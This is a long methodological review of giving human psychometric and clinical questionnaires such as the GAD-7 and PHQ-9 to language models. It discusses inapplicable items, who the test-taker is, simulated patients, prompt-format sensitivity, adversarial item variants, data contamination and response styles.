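Models often claim bodily symptoms, especially when playing a person. *The Average Patient* (2026) tested 17 models playing psychiatric patients. When their total scores were fairly high, the models reported every GAD-7 symptom, and every PHQ-9 symptom except self-harm, at least 99% of the time. For real people with the same totals, the figure was 47% to 62%.

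A PHQ-9 score of 10 can come from a model that denies all bodily symptoms but reports severe low mood, or from one that reports mild symptoms of every kind, including poor sleep. The cutoff is stricter for the first model than for a person, because fewer items can add to its score. The second model gets some of its points for symptoms it cannot have. Models also differ in how readily they report such symptoms. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models and found that one dimension accounted for 47.1% of the differences between models' questionnaire scores. Models at one end of this dimension tended to agree more with items about bodily symptoms and distress, although item meaning predicted this pattern only weakly.

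Dropping the PHQ-9's bodily items and scaling up the score on the rest does not restore the cutoff's meaning. The adjustment is equivalent to lowering the cutoff from 10 out of 27 to about 5.6 out of 15. It assumes that the missing answers would have resembled the others, which may be reasonable when a person skips a line but makes no sense for items that cannot apply. The PHQ has an official two-item version, the PHQ-2, but researchers checked it separately against diagnoses in people.

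### Rewording the items or allowing "not applicable"

Some researchers change the questions so that a model can answer them. Khadangi and colleagues used the phrase "over your recent interactions with users", which they meant to preserve what each item measures. It suits a chatbot better than "over the past week", but answer options that count days, such as "nearly every day" on the GAD-7, have no clear meaning over a set of interactions. A model in a new session may also have no record of those interactions. The standard two-week period fits the answer options, but the model cannot recall that period.

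*Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) describes broader changes to a 42-item wellbeing questionnaire called the Ryff scale. The researchers replaced references to colleagues, social life and bodily emotions with terms they considered equivalent for a model.

Whether such replacements are equivalent has to be tested, and the evidence so far is discouraging. In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) tried different wordings for items about warmth, absorption and other positive experiences. Paraphrases worked as long as they still described an experience, but answers to versions that described a function, with phrases such as "I process", no longer varied with the rest of the scale.

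They also compared the models' scores under a neutral instruction with their scores under an instruction to answer about their own functional counterpart of each human state. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.60 on a scale of distress and other "unsafe" self-descriptions and at 0.43 on the scale of positive experiences. The adapted instruction therefore changed which models scored high, as well as how high they scored. A reworded item needs its own evidence, even if it suits a model better, because it is a new item.

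Letting a model leave an item unanswered avoids forcing it to make a false claim. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, did this with nine models and seven questionnaires on personality, morality and social attitudes. They recorded "NA" when a model had not given a valid answer after a set series of retries. Overall, 13.3% of items were recorded this way, ranging from 1.9% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite to 37.8% for DeepSeek-V3.2. The share was 27.4% for items on emotional stability but below 3.4% for items on dominance or sadistic impulses. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites a higher refusal rate, nearly 30%, for human questionnaires across major models.

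The contrast between emotional stability and dominance suggests that models treat some questions about feelings as inapplicable. But Shao and colleagues' NA category also includes refusals and badly formatted answers. Every model gave more NA responses in English than in Chinese. Applicability alone cannot explain this difference, because a question about feelings is equally applicable in both languages.

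NA answers also leave the total incomplete. Scoring them as zero treats "this does not apply to me" as "I do not have this symptom", while leaving them out lowers the highest possible score. A model that answered NA to the four bodily PHQ-9 items would give a more accurate record, but its total would not be comparable with the cutoff of 10.

### Who the test-taker is

A person's questionnaire score clearly belongs to that person, but a language model's score could belong to several things. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) discusses these candidates as part of a philosophical debate about where a mind would be located if a model had one. One candidate is the model itself, meaning its design and trained weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Another is the model as it runs in a single conversation. A third is the persona, the character the model takes on, such as a helpful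 assistant.

Beckmann and Butlin favour the single conversation and two versions of the persona view as accounts of what counts as the individual. One objection they report to choosing the weights is that the same weights produce very different behaviour in different contexts. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because one conversation can move between machines and one machine can handle many conversations. Someone scoring a questionnaire has to make a similar choice, even if they think no mind is involved.

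Suppose a model takes the GAD-7 in 25 new sessions with the same prompt and scores 10 or higher in 20 of them. The meaning of that 80% depends on what counts as the test-taker.

| Test-taker | What the 25 sessions are | What the 80% estimates |
|---|---|---|
| The trained weights | 25 measurements of one test-taker | How often the model screens positive with this prompt |
| The persona | Repeated measurements of one character, if the same character answers each time | How often that character screens positive |
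| The session | 25 test-takers, measured once each | The share of such sessions that screen positive |

If the test-taker is the weights, more runs give a more precise average, but only for the prompt used. The same test-takers then score high in the warm frame and near zero in the neutral one, so they have no single anxiety score.

If the test-taker is the persona, those scores do not conflict, because different personas may have answered. But the high score is then evidence about the therapy client, not about the assistant that helps someone with a spreadsheet. How much the persona changes the score depends on the model. Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues tested 41 models and scored their agreement with distress items from 0 to 1. The lowest-scoring quarter averaged 0.19 when answering as themselves and 0.47 when simulating a person. The highest-scoring quarter rose only from 0.54 to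 0.58.

If the test-taker is the session, the questionnaire covers two weeks before the test-taker existed. Retesting is also difficult, because the model can see its first set of answers when it gives the second. Running 25 sessions is a poor substitute for surveying 25 people, since the sessions share the same weights and prompt. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (Keough, 2026), an audit of simulated patients, ran each prompt 30 times and treated the results as draws from one distribution, not as 30 individuals. Counting all 28,800 runs as separate respondents would have made the standard errors four to seven times too small.

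Asking a model who it is does not settle whether to treat it as an individual or a population, because training can change the answer. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on five accounts of what "I" refers to, including the weights, a single instance and the whole model family. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) lists the choice between individual and population as an open problem. A report of repeated scores should therefore at least state which choice it makes.

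### The "ontological error" argument

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* that using a human test to attribute human traits to a model is an "ontological error" unless researchers have validated the test for models. They compare it to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but nobody would conclude from a reading of zero that the robot was dead.

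Psychologists build a test by defining a trait, writing items that should reflect it, and using a particular population's answers to estimate how strongly each item does so. Sühr and colleagues argue that the items may relate to the trait differently in models, or that the trait may have no counterpart in them, since psychologists developed the concept by studying people with bodies and social lives. They adopt a definition of validity that covers both problems, under which a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. They mainly discuss personality and intelligence tests, but a clinical cutoff has to meet the same conditions and also requires diagnoses.

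Their worked example is a personality item about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things. Open-mindedness explained about 36% of the variation in answers among 470 people, but about 6% across 100 runs of GPT-4. The authors conclude that the item cannot measure GPT-4's personality.

This example is weaker than the general argument because it treats each run as a separate person. If the test-taker is instead the model's weights, the comparison resembles asking one person the same question 100 times and finding that the variation in their answers does not follow the pattern of differences between people. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating a model as a population is disputable. They also had to exclude 18 of the questionnaire's 60 items because GPT-4's answers to them never varied.

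The word "ontological" also overstates the argument. Everyone knows that a robot arm has no pulse, but Sühr and colleagues accept that nobody can prove that models lack personality. They argue that evidence for interpreting a model's scores like a person's is missing, which is reason enough not to apply clinical cutoffs to models. This applies to low scores too, so without validation, a GAD-7 score of 0 does not show that a model is free of anxiety.

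*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) objects to this kind of validation. It considers tests of measurement invariance, which check whether items work the same way in different groups, irrelevant to models because they often fail between human cultures too. But when such a test fails between two human groups, psychologists have reason to distrust comparisons between them. Failures between cultures are therefore a reason to be more cautious about people, and they don't justify relaxing the standard for models.

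### Human bands as a descriptive scale

Khadangi and colleagues say they use human thresholds only as "a common descriptive scale". This avoids the error that Sühr and colleagues describe, because it attributes no trait to the model. The bands still have one legitimate use, which is to describe the answers. "A person who gave these answers would be in the severe band" is true of the answers, and it may help predict how a user would react to them.

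The bands are of little use for comparing models, though. As the PHQ-9 example shows, two models can reach the same total in ways that put very different demands on them. The step from 9 to 10 matters in people because of what diagnostic interviews found on either side of it, and no comparable finding exists for models. Researchers who only want to put different questionnaires on one scale can convert the totals to a 0–100 range, as Fedorinina and colleagues did, and publish the answers to each item.

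### Models that simulate people

Another defence of human cutoffs applies when the prompt asks the model to answer as a person, as Fedorinina and colleagues' prompt did. The respondent is then a fictional human with a body, a past two weeks and possibly a diagnosis, so the usual cutoff seems appropriate. But the score then can't support any claim about the model's own condition, and the defence works only if simulated people score the way real people do, which Keough tested.

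Keough asked four inexpensive models to complete the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without the self-harm item, for people with 120 different combinations of race, gender identity, income and relationship status. The prompt described each person either as a clinician would or in the first person, and asked for statistically likely answers. Keough then compared the scores with results from a national health survey of American adults.

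Individually, the simulated patients looked plausible. Of those scoring 10 or more, 97.3% reported low mood or loss of interest on at least more than half the days, as a diagnosis of depression would require. As a population, they did not resemble real people:

- Average scores were 2.8 to 5.5 points too high in every group for which the survey had figures.
- In the main comparison, 18.2% of simulated patients scored 10 or more, compared with 7.5% of real adults.
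- None of the 14,400 simulated patients in that comparison scored 20 or more, whereas about one real adult in 170 does.
- When Keough ran the same prompt twice, the severity band changed about a third of the time, and about one pair in five fell on opposite sides of the cutoff.

Some of the excess may come from differences in how the scores were collected. Interviewers asked the survey questions aloud, which can make people less willing to admit to symptoms, and the models saw only the questionnaire's name, not its items. Against the most recent survey, in which people answered privately, the gap shrank by about one point but remained in every group. Applying the same correction to every score would not remove the errors, because they differed between groups. In the survey, Black adults scored 0.33 points higher than White adults on average, while the simulated Black patients scored 0.13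 points lower than the simulated White patients, though this 0.13-point difference could be due to chance.

*The Average Patient* adds a comparison between simulated and real people with the same total. On most of the questionnaires, the simulated patients reported nearly every symptom at a middling level, and their answers varied 1.5 to 11 times less than real people's. When the prompt described the patient as mildly, moderately, moderately severely or severely depressed, the median PHQ-9 totals were 12, 17, 21 and 25. The first three are all above the band of the same name, so the typical "mildly depressed" patient screened positive. (The models may have read "mildly depressed" as a diagnosis, which would justify a score of 10 or more.)

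The most effective remedy was to give the model a real person's PHQ-9 answers and have it express them in an interview, which restored half to two thirds of the variation between patients. A cutoff makes more sense for these simulated patients, but only because their symptoms came from a real person.

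## Changing the order, format and wording of the questions

A score is only worth interpreting if it stays much the same when irrelevant details of the questionnaire change. Someone who worries nearly every day should report it whether the worry item comes second or sixth, and whether "nearly every day" is the first answer on the list or the last. This is hard to check in people because they remember the questionnaire and get bored with it. A language model with its memory switched off retains nothing from earlier sessions, so a researcher can give it the GAD-7 in hundreds of arrangements and compare the totals.

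The researcher first changes only how the published items are presented, then rewrites the items themselves. Rewriting can expose more problems, but the results are harder to interpret because new wording may change an item's meaning.

### The same items in a different arrangement

Most of the evidence comes from personality questionnaires, in which the test-taker rates how well statements such as "I worry about things" describe them. Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023), in *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, collected three prompts that different research teams had written for giving such tests to models. One lists lettered options, one lists numbered options, and one simply asks for a number from 1 to 5. Gupta and colleagues used each prompt to give ChatGPT and three Llama 2 models the same 300 statements, 60 for each of five traits. They then repeated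 the exercise with each scale reversed. The temperature was close to zero, so chance played little part in the answers. ChatGPT's average scores for neuroticism, on a scale from 1 to 5, were:

| Prompt | Original scale direction | Reversed scale direction |
|---|---|---|
| Lettered options | 4.27 | 4.02 |
| Numbered options | 3.20 | 3.75 |
| A number from 1 to 5 | 2.52 | 3.55 |

The highest and lowest scores are 1.75 points apart on a scale with a range of 4. The same proportional shift on the GAD-7 would be about nine points. Across all five traits, 29 of 30 comparisons between arrangements showed a statistically significant difference for ChatGPT, and 19 to 26 of 30 did for the Llama 2 models. ChatGPT's scores on the other four traits also fell from the lettered prompt to the plain-number prompt, so the prompt that made it look calmer also made it look less sociable and less conscientious.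 This suggests that the model used the scale differently. Reversing the options makes no such difference in people, according to the studies that Gupta and colleagues cite.

Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable*, tried smaller changes on 17 models. They used 693 yes-or-no questions from 39 questionnaires, leaving out those on mental health. Some changes were trivial, such as an extra space after a colon or "Response" in place of "Answer". GPT-4 gave the same answer 88% to 95% of the time. A single added space stopped Falcon-7B, a small model, from giving valid answers at all. When they asked for "No or Yes" instead of "Yes or No", most models kept the same answer more than 70% of the time. Shu and colleagues warn against reading too much into this result, because a model that says yes to everything would score 100%.

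Those models are now several generations old. *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2025) is a larger study that covers newer ones. The researchers put the 71 items of two personality questionnaires into 250 random orders and gave them to open models with 1 billion to more than 400 billion weights. They set the temperature to zero so that sampling could not explain differences between orders. Larger models gave more consistent answers, but even the largest had standard deviations above 0.3 points on a five-point scale.

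Not every model is this sensitive. *CAPE* (2025) compared three ways of ordering a personality questionnaire and found that GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo kept stable profiles, as people do, while Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B shifted considerably. The shifts were largest when all the items for one trait were grouped together, as they normally are in the GAD-7, whose seven items are all about anxiety. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* reports that Coda-Forno and colleagues combined alternate forms of an anxiety questionnaire with shuffled answer options and found acceptable reliability in six of 12 models.

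Item order can affect answers only if the earlier items are still in the session. Asking each item in a new session removes this effect, but it also changes the test because the model no longer sees its previous answers. Tosato and colleagues found that keeping those answers in view made the four largest models in this comparison more consistent and the 19 smaller ones much less consistent. Earlier work from the same group (Tosato, Lemay and colleagues, 2024, *Personality at Scale*) found that including the conversation so far made answers more variable, except in large models that received one question at a time. ChatGPT's worry score in PsAIch collapsed when all the items came in one prompt, which is an extreme case of the same sensitivity to format. Consistency within a session is weak evidence of a stable trait, since a model can achieve it by matching what it has already written.

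Tosato and colleagues compared reasoning and non-reasoning versions of several models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and found that answers varied more when the models reasoned first. In the GPT-OSS models, answers varied more the longer the model reasoned. The researchers attribute this to the model writing a different justification each time, which then leads to a different answer. They ran the comparison at a temperature of 0.6, so the figures include some sampling noise. Both Claude models have since had successors, and the size of the effect may be different now.

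Temperature is the easiest setting to vary and probably the least informative. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions to answer in character and found that prompt format affected the results more than temperature did. So repeating one prompt many times can make a score look more stable than it is. *PTCBENCH* (2026) measured each system's personality five times under neutral conditions, found very little variation and concluded that models have a stable baseline with fairly low neuroticism. But the scores changed when the same systems were placed in different locations and life events. In one system that runs models as agents, conscientiousness fell by nearly 20 points in several locations.

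When a model's results differ between languages, such as the difference in unanswered items that Shao and colleagues found, the cause can be the translation as well as the model. Tests should therefore use published translations, so that a change in score is less likely to reflect a poorly translated item.

Seven items have 5,040 possible orders, and reversing the answer options doubles that, so testing every arrangement is impractical. The survey *Humanizing LLMs* (2025) describes a study by Huang and colleagues that covered 2,500 combinations of instructions, item wordings, languages, option labels and option orders. For a seven-item questionnaire, a random sample of item orders under each format is usually enough to show whether the total score changes by half a point or by five points.

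### How a cutoff magnifies a small shift

Suppose a model takes the GAD-7 with the answer options in their usual order. It answers "several days" to five items and "more than half the days" to two, for a total of 9. When the researcher reverses the options, two of the "several days" answers become "more than half the days" and the total rises to 11. The change is less than a tenth of the scale, but it moves the severity band from "mild" to "moderate" and the screening result from negative to positive. A rise from 11 to 13 would have changed neither the band nor the screening result.

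The figure from Tosato and colleagues gives a rough idea of how often this would happen. Suppose each GAD-7 answer varied across arrangements with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. If the seven answers vary independently, their variances add up, and the total has a standard deviation of √7 × 0.3, or about 0.8. If all seven rise and fall together, it is 7 × 0.3, or 2.1. Assuming that the totals follow a bell curve, the share of runs that reach the cutoff would be:

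| Model's average total | Runs scoring 10 or more if answers vary independently | Runs scoring 10 or more if answers vary together |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | under 1% | under 1% |
| 7 | under 1% | 12% |
| 9 | 27% | 41% |
| 10 | 73% | 59% |
| 12 | over 99% | 88% |

A model that averages 9 would screen positive in a quarter to two fifths of runs, so a researcher who ran the questionnaire once could report either label. The same variation hardly matters for a model that averages 4, and it is far too small to explain the 13-point gap between the warm and neutral frames in the experiment by Khadangi and colleagues. But the table leaves out chance variation between runs of the same prompt, which alone moved some of Keough's simulated patients across the cutoff.

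A report would be more informative if it replaced "moderate anxiety" with the share of runs that reached the cutoff and the range of totals, for example "10 or more in 8 of 20 runs, with totals from 6 to 12". That share would still be a rough estimate, because with only 20 runs the long-run share could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 61%.

As with frames, the overall share depends on the mix of arrangements, so the results for each format should be reported separately. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, presented every questionnaire with the scale running in both directions and averaged the two scores. Averaging offsets a preference for whichever option comes first but hides its strength. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024) instead rated several published tests separately for sensitivity to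 the prompt, the option order and paraphrasing, so readers can see where a score is weak.

### Rewriting the items

An adversarial item variant is a test item reworded so that the answer should change if the original score was an artefact. The table gives invented variants of the GAD-7 item about trouble relaxing, for a model that answered the original with "nearly every day".

| Variant | Example | Answer that would count against the original score |
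|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Finding it hard to unwind" | Much lower than before |
| Negation | "Having no trouble relaxing" | Still "nearly every day" |
| Opposite meaning | "Feeling calm and at ease" | Still "nearly every day" |
| New scenario | "Still bracing for the next problem when there is nothing left to do" | "Not at all" |
| Control item | "Waking with a sore jaw from clenching your teeth" | Anything but "not at all" |

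Paraphrasing the questions tests whether a score depends on the published items' exact wording. Tosato and colleagues had a language model write 100 versions of each question, and two of the researchers checked and improved them. Paraphrasing made answers vary more than reordering did in the four largest models, but smaller models showed no clear difference. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) also found that models' results varied across three phrasings of the same items.

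Some of this change may be legitimate. "Finding it hard to unwind" sounds a little milder than "trouble relaxing", so a slightly lower answer would be reasonable. Researchers usually check this by giving both versions to people. If people answer the two alike and the model does not, the model's score depends on the wording.

Tosato and colleagues adapted questionnaires for language models and describe these versions as preliminary. They changed "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", which someone who isn't depressed could agree with if their job is to look for hazards. The adapted versions were about as unstable as the originals, so questions that make sense only for humans cannot be the sole cause of the instability.

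A score can also stay the same when items are paraphrased because the model may be responding to an item's topic and missing what it states. A researcher can test for this by changing an item's meaning while keeping nearly all its words, which should change the answer. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) did this in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, using 30 short descriptions of good and bad behaviour. 374 people and four models rated the behaviour from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Each person saw either the original or the altered versions.

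| Description | People's average | GPT-4o-mini's average |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off a local elder's beard to shame him | −2.94 | −3.90 |
| Cut off a local elder's beard to shave him | 0.48 | −3.82 |
| Campaigned to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 | 3.86 |
| Campaigned to release rightfully convicted prisoners | −1.35 | 3.81 |

The models' ratings of the original descriptions closely matched people's, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. Altering the descriptions changed people's ratings by 2.2 points on average and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42. The correlation between original and altered ratings was 0.54 for people, 0.99 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.80 for Llama 3.1, and 0.83 for Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 trained on millions of human responses from psychology experiments. The differences between people's correlation and those of Llama 3.1 and Centaur were not statistically significant, but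 a separate analysis found that the alterations affected these two models' ratings differently from people's.

These results are about judging other people's conduct, and the models are old. Some of the altered items are odd (one involves shutting a lift door on an elderly mosquito), which may have made people's ratings less predictable. Newer models may well detect such changes more reliably. The method is still easy to apply to a clinical questionnaire. If a model gives the same answer to "trouble relaxing" and "trouble relaxing other people", its answer to the original item is weak evidence about its own difficulty relaxing.

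Negating a statement can show whether a model agrees, or picks a particular option, regardless of what the statement says. Shu and colleagues reversed the meaning of statements by inserting a word such as "not" or by rephrasing, which should have flipped the answers. For 10 of the 15 models tested this way, the answers flipped about half the time or less, which is no better than answering at random. All the models did worse with rephrasing, which leaves no "not" for them to react to. Only GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Flan-T5-XL met the researchers' minimum standard of 60% on negation and on the order and labels of the answer options.

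Shu and colleagues also tried giving the models an identity. Every version they tried, including the plain instruction "You are a normal person", made the answers to negated questions less consistent on average. An instruction that gets a model to answer more items, like the similar one Fedorinina and colleagues used, may therefore make the answers less dependable.

Negating a question works best when the answer is yes or no. On the GAD-7's frequency scale, a test-taker who has trouble relaxing every day would have to answer "not at all" to "having no trouble relaxing". People can easily misread this double negative too, so one wrong answer from a model is weak evidence. Answers that fail to flip across many items are much stronger evidence.

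**Opposite-meaning items** avoid the double negative. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) used a personality questionnaire that includes statements with opposite meanings for each trait, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". Among 20,993 people, the correlation between agreement with the worried statements and agreement with the calm ones was −0.82. Among 56 models it was +0.68, so models that agreed more with the worried statements also tended to agree more with the calm ones. Five models gave every statement the same number. The correlation was weaker for the ten proprietary models than for the open ones, but it was still positive and well outside the human range.

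The GAD-7 and the PHQ-9 cannot by themselves reveal a habit of choosing the same option, because a higher answer means more symptoms on every item. A researcher has to add items with the opposite meaning, such as "feeling calm" to go with "trouble relaxing". Matching answers to such a pair can still be coherent, since calm is more than the absence of anxiety. A model that answers "not at all" to both may be accurately describing a system that experiences neither. Middling answers to both can also make sense, as a person can be tense on some days and calm on others. "Nearly every day" to both is much harder to explain except as a habit of choosing that option.

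**New scenarios** describe a symptom without using its usual name, to catch models that recognise what an item measures and answer to fit. Song and colleagues found that eight open models could identify the trait behind items from well-known questionnaires, because the wording makes it plain. When the researchers rewrote the items to be less obvious, the models' answers to items about the same trait agreed less with one another. This suggests that recognition had produced some of the earlier agreement. But less obvious items may also be poorer measures. Comparing how much people's answers diverge on the same rewrites would help separate the two explanations.

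Rewriting a question as a scenario is the change most likely to alter its meaning. For example, bracing for the next problem could be a sign of anxiety or of diligence, and an assistant trained to anticipate errors might describe itself that way without meaning that it is distressed. It is better to use several different scenarios for each symptom, because they are unlikely to share the same unintended meaning.

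**Control items** are statements that no model could truthfully endorse. If a model reports a sore jaw as readily as trouble relaxing, it is probably role-playing a human or agreeing to any symptom it is shown. The PHQ-9's items on sleep and appetite can serve as controls. *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?* (2023) used a prompt with no item content to see which option each model preferred when there was nothing to rate. If a model's answer to a real item matches this preference, the item's content may have had little influence on the answer.

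The interpretation of a control item depends on the prompt. If the prompt tells the model to play a human patient, reporting a sore jaw is good role play. Denying a sore jaw only modestly supports the model's other answers. It shows that the model distinguishes bodily symptoms from other symptoms, but its reports of the others could still come from a script about anxious machines.

The choice of variants can bias the result, because anyone who writes enough paraphrases will eventually find one that lowers a score and another that raises it. Meyer and colleagues showed that a model's apparent profile changes with the items used, and that a researcher can manufacture a profile by choosing which items to include. Researchers should therefore choose the variants and decide how large a change counts as a failure before seeing the model's answers.

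### Questionnaires the model already knows

Models have usually been trained on text about the questionnaires they take. *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of the field by Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), calls this data contamination, in which a model trained on the test items may reproduce a memorised pattern instead of revealing a trait. Clinical questionnaires are familiar to models too, and the models in the four-frame experiment named the GAD-7.

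Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, measured how far such knowledge goes. They tested 21 models on four well-known questionnaires about personality, values and morality, with tasks that included the following:

- Fill in the most important word of an item after the researchers have removed it.
- Name the trait that an item measures.
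- Give the official score for each answer option, including items where agreement counts as less of the trait.
- Choose the answer that produces a given target score.

The first two columns of results in the table below show higher numbers for more knowledge. The last two columns give the average error in points, so lower numbers mean more knowledge. Naming the trait is scored with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many items the model assigned to each trait correctly with how many it missed.

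| Model | Missing words recovered | Naming the trait (F1) | Error in scoring answers | Error in hitting a target score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64% | 0.98 | 0.16 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41% | 0.95 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 33% | 0.88 | 2.29 | 0.60 |
| Average of 21 models | 39% | 0.94 | 0.44 | 0.45 |

Guessing would give an F1 score of 0.2 on a questionnaire with five traits. On five-point scales, it would give errors of about 1.6 points when scoring answers and 1.7 points when answering to reach a target score. GPT-5 was close to perfect on every task except filling in missing words. Llama 3.1 405B did worse than guessing at scoring answers but much better at reaching target scores. Within each family, larger models generally showed more knowledge of the questionnaires, so today's models probably have at least as much.

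Memory explains only part of this. A reader who had never seen the questionnaire could tell that an item about worrying measures neuroticism, and that agreeing with "I keep my cool" should lower the score. The tasks that test memory most directly gave weaker results. When Han and colleagues asked the models to write out an item from its number alone, the average similarity to the real item was 0.31, about the same as the 0.32 for a generic definition of the trait. GPT-5 reached 0.56, which is hard to explain without some recall.

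Whether a model remembers the GAD-7 or works out its purpose during the test matters little for interpreting a clinical score, because either way it can produce almost any total the situation seems to call for. Han and colleagues told the models which score to aim for, so they measured whether models can hit a target, not whether they tend to do so without being told. But a prompt that casts the model as a distressed client, or as a system that should not claim feelings, may imply a target without stating one.

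Changing the order of the items does little to stop the model recognising them. Paraphrasing removes the familiar wording but leaves the purpose obvious. Scenarios that never name the symptom disguise the test best, but they also change the meaning of the items most. New items become familiar too once researchers publish them and later models train on the text, so a lasting test needs a supply of unpublished items.

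### When the score does not move

If a model's GAD-7 total drops from 15 to 4 when the answer options are reversed, neither score can be taken as its level of anxiety. Failing this check is informative even if nobody knows the right score. Passing is much less informative, because some very poor ways of answering also produce stable scores. A model that chose "not at all" for every question would score zero on every reordering and paraphrase of the GAD-7. The problem would show up only if the questions were negated, replaced with their opposites or otherwise changed in meaning.

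Scores can be stable and still be wrong. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) had six models play patients whose real scores on an eating-disorder questionnaire had been published. Over 50 separate conversations, the scores typically varied by 2% to 4% of their average in five of the six models, and 30% of the item-and-condition combinations produced the same answer all 50 times. Yet the total scores were higher than the patients' real ones. The models scored near the bottom of the scale when they played healthy people, so they did not inflate scores in every role.

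The study also gave the models the questionnaire without a patient to play, and their scores ranged across nearly the whole scale, depending on the model. Comparing the simulated patients' scores with the published ones showed how far off the models were. There are no published scores to compare with when a model answers as itself, so if one model reliably scores near the top and another near the bottom, repeating the questionnaire cannot show whether either score is right.

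## Separating response style from reported symptoms

A model can also get the same score every time because it has a fixed habit of answering, whatever symptoms the questions name. Psychologists call such a habit a response style. Some styles raise a clinical total and others lower it, and the total alone on the PHQ-9 or GAD-7 does not show how many points are due to style.

### How each style moves a total

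Acquiescence is agreeing with statements regardless of their content. Although the GAD-7 has no statements to agree with, a test-taker with this habit would tend to confirm whatever symptom an item names, which raises the total. A related habit is preferring one answer, such as the word "no", the number 1 or whichever option comes first. This moves item scores towards the value of that answer, so it can raise one model's total and lower another's.

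Some test-takers avoid the ends of a scale and others favour them. Avoiding the ends distorts scores on a symptom questionnaire, because a healthy person should choose the lowest option on most items. A test-taker that never chooses "not at all" or "nearly every day" must score between 7 and 14 on the GAD-7 and between 9 and 18 on the PHQ-9. These ranges exclude both the minimal and severe bands, whatever symptoms the test-taker has.

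Random answers also produce high totals. If all four options are equally likely, the average total is 10.5 on the GAD-7 and 13.5 on the PHQ-9. A test-taker answering this way would reach the cutoff of 10 about 63% of the time on the GAD-7 and 88% of the time on the PHQ-9.

Models tend to avoid the ends of a scale, at least when they play survey respondents. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, gave 37 models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and had them answer questionnaires about work. A single simulated employee's answers had a standard deviation of 0.79 points, compared with 1.19 for a real employee's. In *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), people chose an extreme answer 27% of the time, compared with 2.4% for GPT-5.4-mini. Neither study used a symptom questionnaire, and models do not always stay in the middle on those. In the neutral sessions of the four-frame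 experiment, they answered "not at all" to almost every question.

Social desirability is the tendency to choose answers that make a good impression. In people it usually lowers symptom scores. In a model it may lower or raise them depending on the role the prompt sets up, because assistants are expected to be calm and therapy clients are expected to have problems to discuss.

### When style cancels out and when it adds up

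Meyer and colleagues describe each answer as the sum of a trait part, a style part and noise:

answer = midpoint + key × (trait − midpoint) + style + noise

The key is +1 for an ordinary item and −1 for a reverse-keyed item, for which agreement counts as less of the trait. A higher trait level therefore raises agreement with ordinary items and lowers it with reverse-keyed items, while the response style shifts agreement with both in the same direction.

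Take a fairly calm test-taker, with a trait level of 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, who leans one point towards agreement on every item. Ignoring noise, the answers to two items about neuroticism would be:

| Item | Answer without style | Answer with style | Neuroticism score with style |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I worry about things" | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| "I keep my cool" (reverse-keyed) | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Average | | | 2 |

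The last column flips the reverse-keyed answer by subtracting it from 6. The two answers then average 2, the correct trait level, because the style added a point to one score and took a point from the other. The raw answers can also be used to measure the style, since they average 4, one point above the midpoint of 3 that they would average without it.

On the GAD-7 and the PHQ-9 every item has a key of +1, so the style never cancels. It adds seven times its size to the GAD-7 total and nine times its size to the PHQ-9 total. A lean of half a point is worth 3.5 points on the first and 4.5 on the second. A model whose trait part comes to 7 on the GAD-7, in the mild band, would then average 10.5 and usually screen positive. No calculation on the seven answers can undo this, since a trait part of 1 per item with a style of 0.5 gives the same answers as a trait part of 1.5 with no style. (The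 formula is only approximate near the ends of the scale. A model that already answers 0 can't go lower, so a lean towards low answers would be invisible.)

Repeating the questionnaire does not remove response style either, because averaging over many runs only cancels random noise. Meyer and colleagues found that a model's style kept much the same direction and size within a questionnaire. High agreement between items does not rule out response style. On questionnaires with few or no reverse-keyed items, Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of how consistently items rise and fall together, was 0.85 to 0.96 for their 56 models. Psychologists would normally take such values as a sign of a coherent trait. On balanced questionnaires the consistency fell to about zero, which suggests that a shared style had produced most of it.

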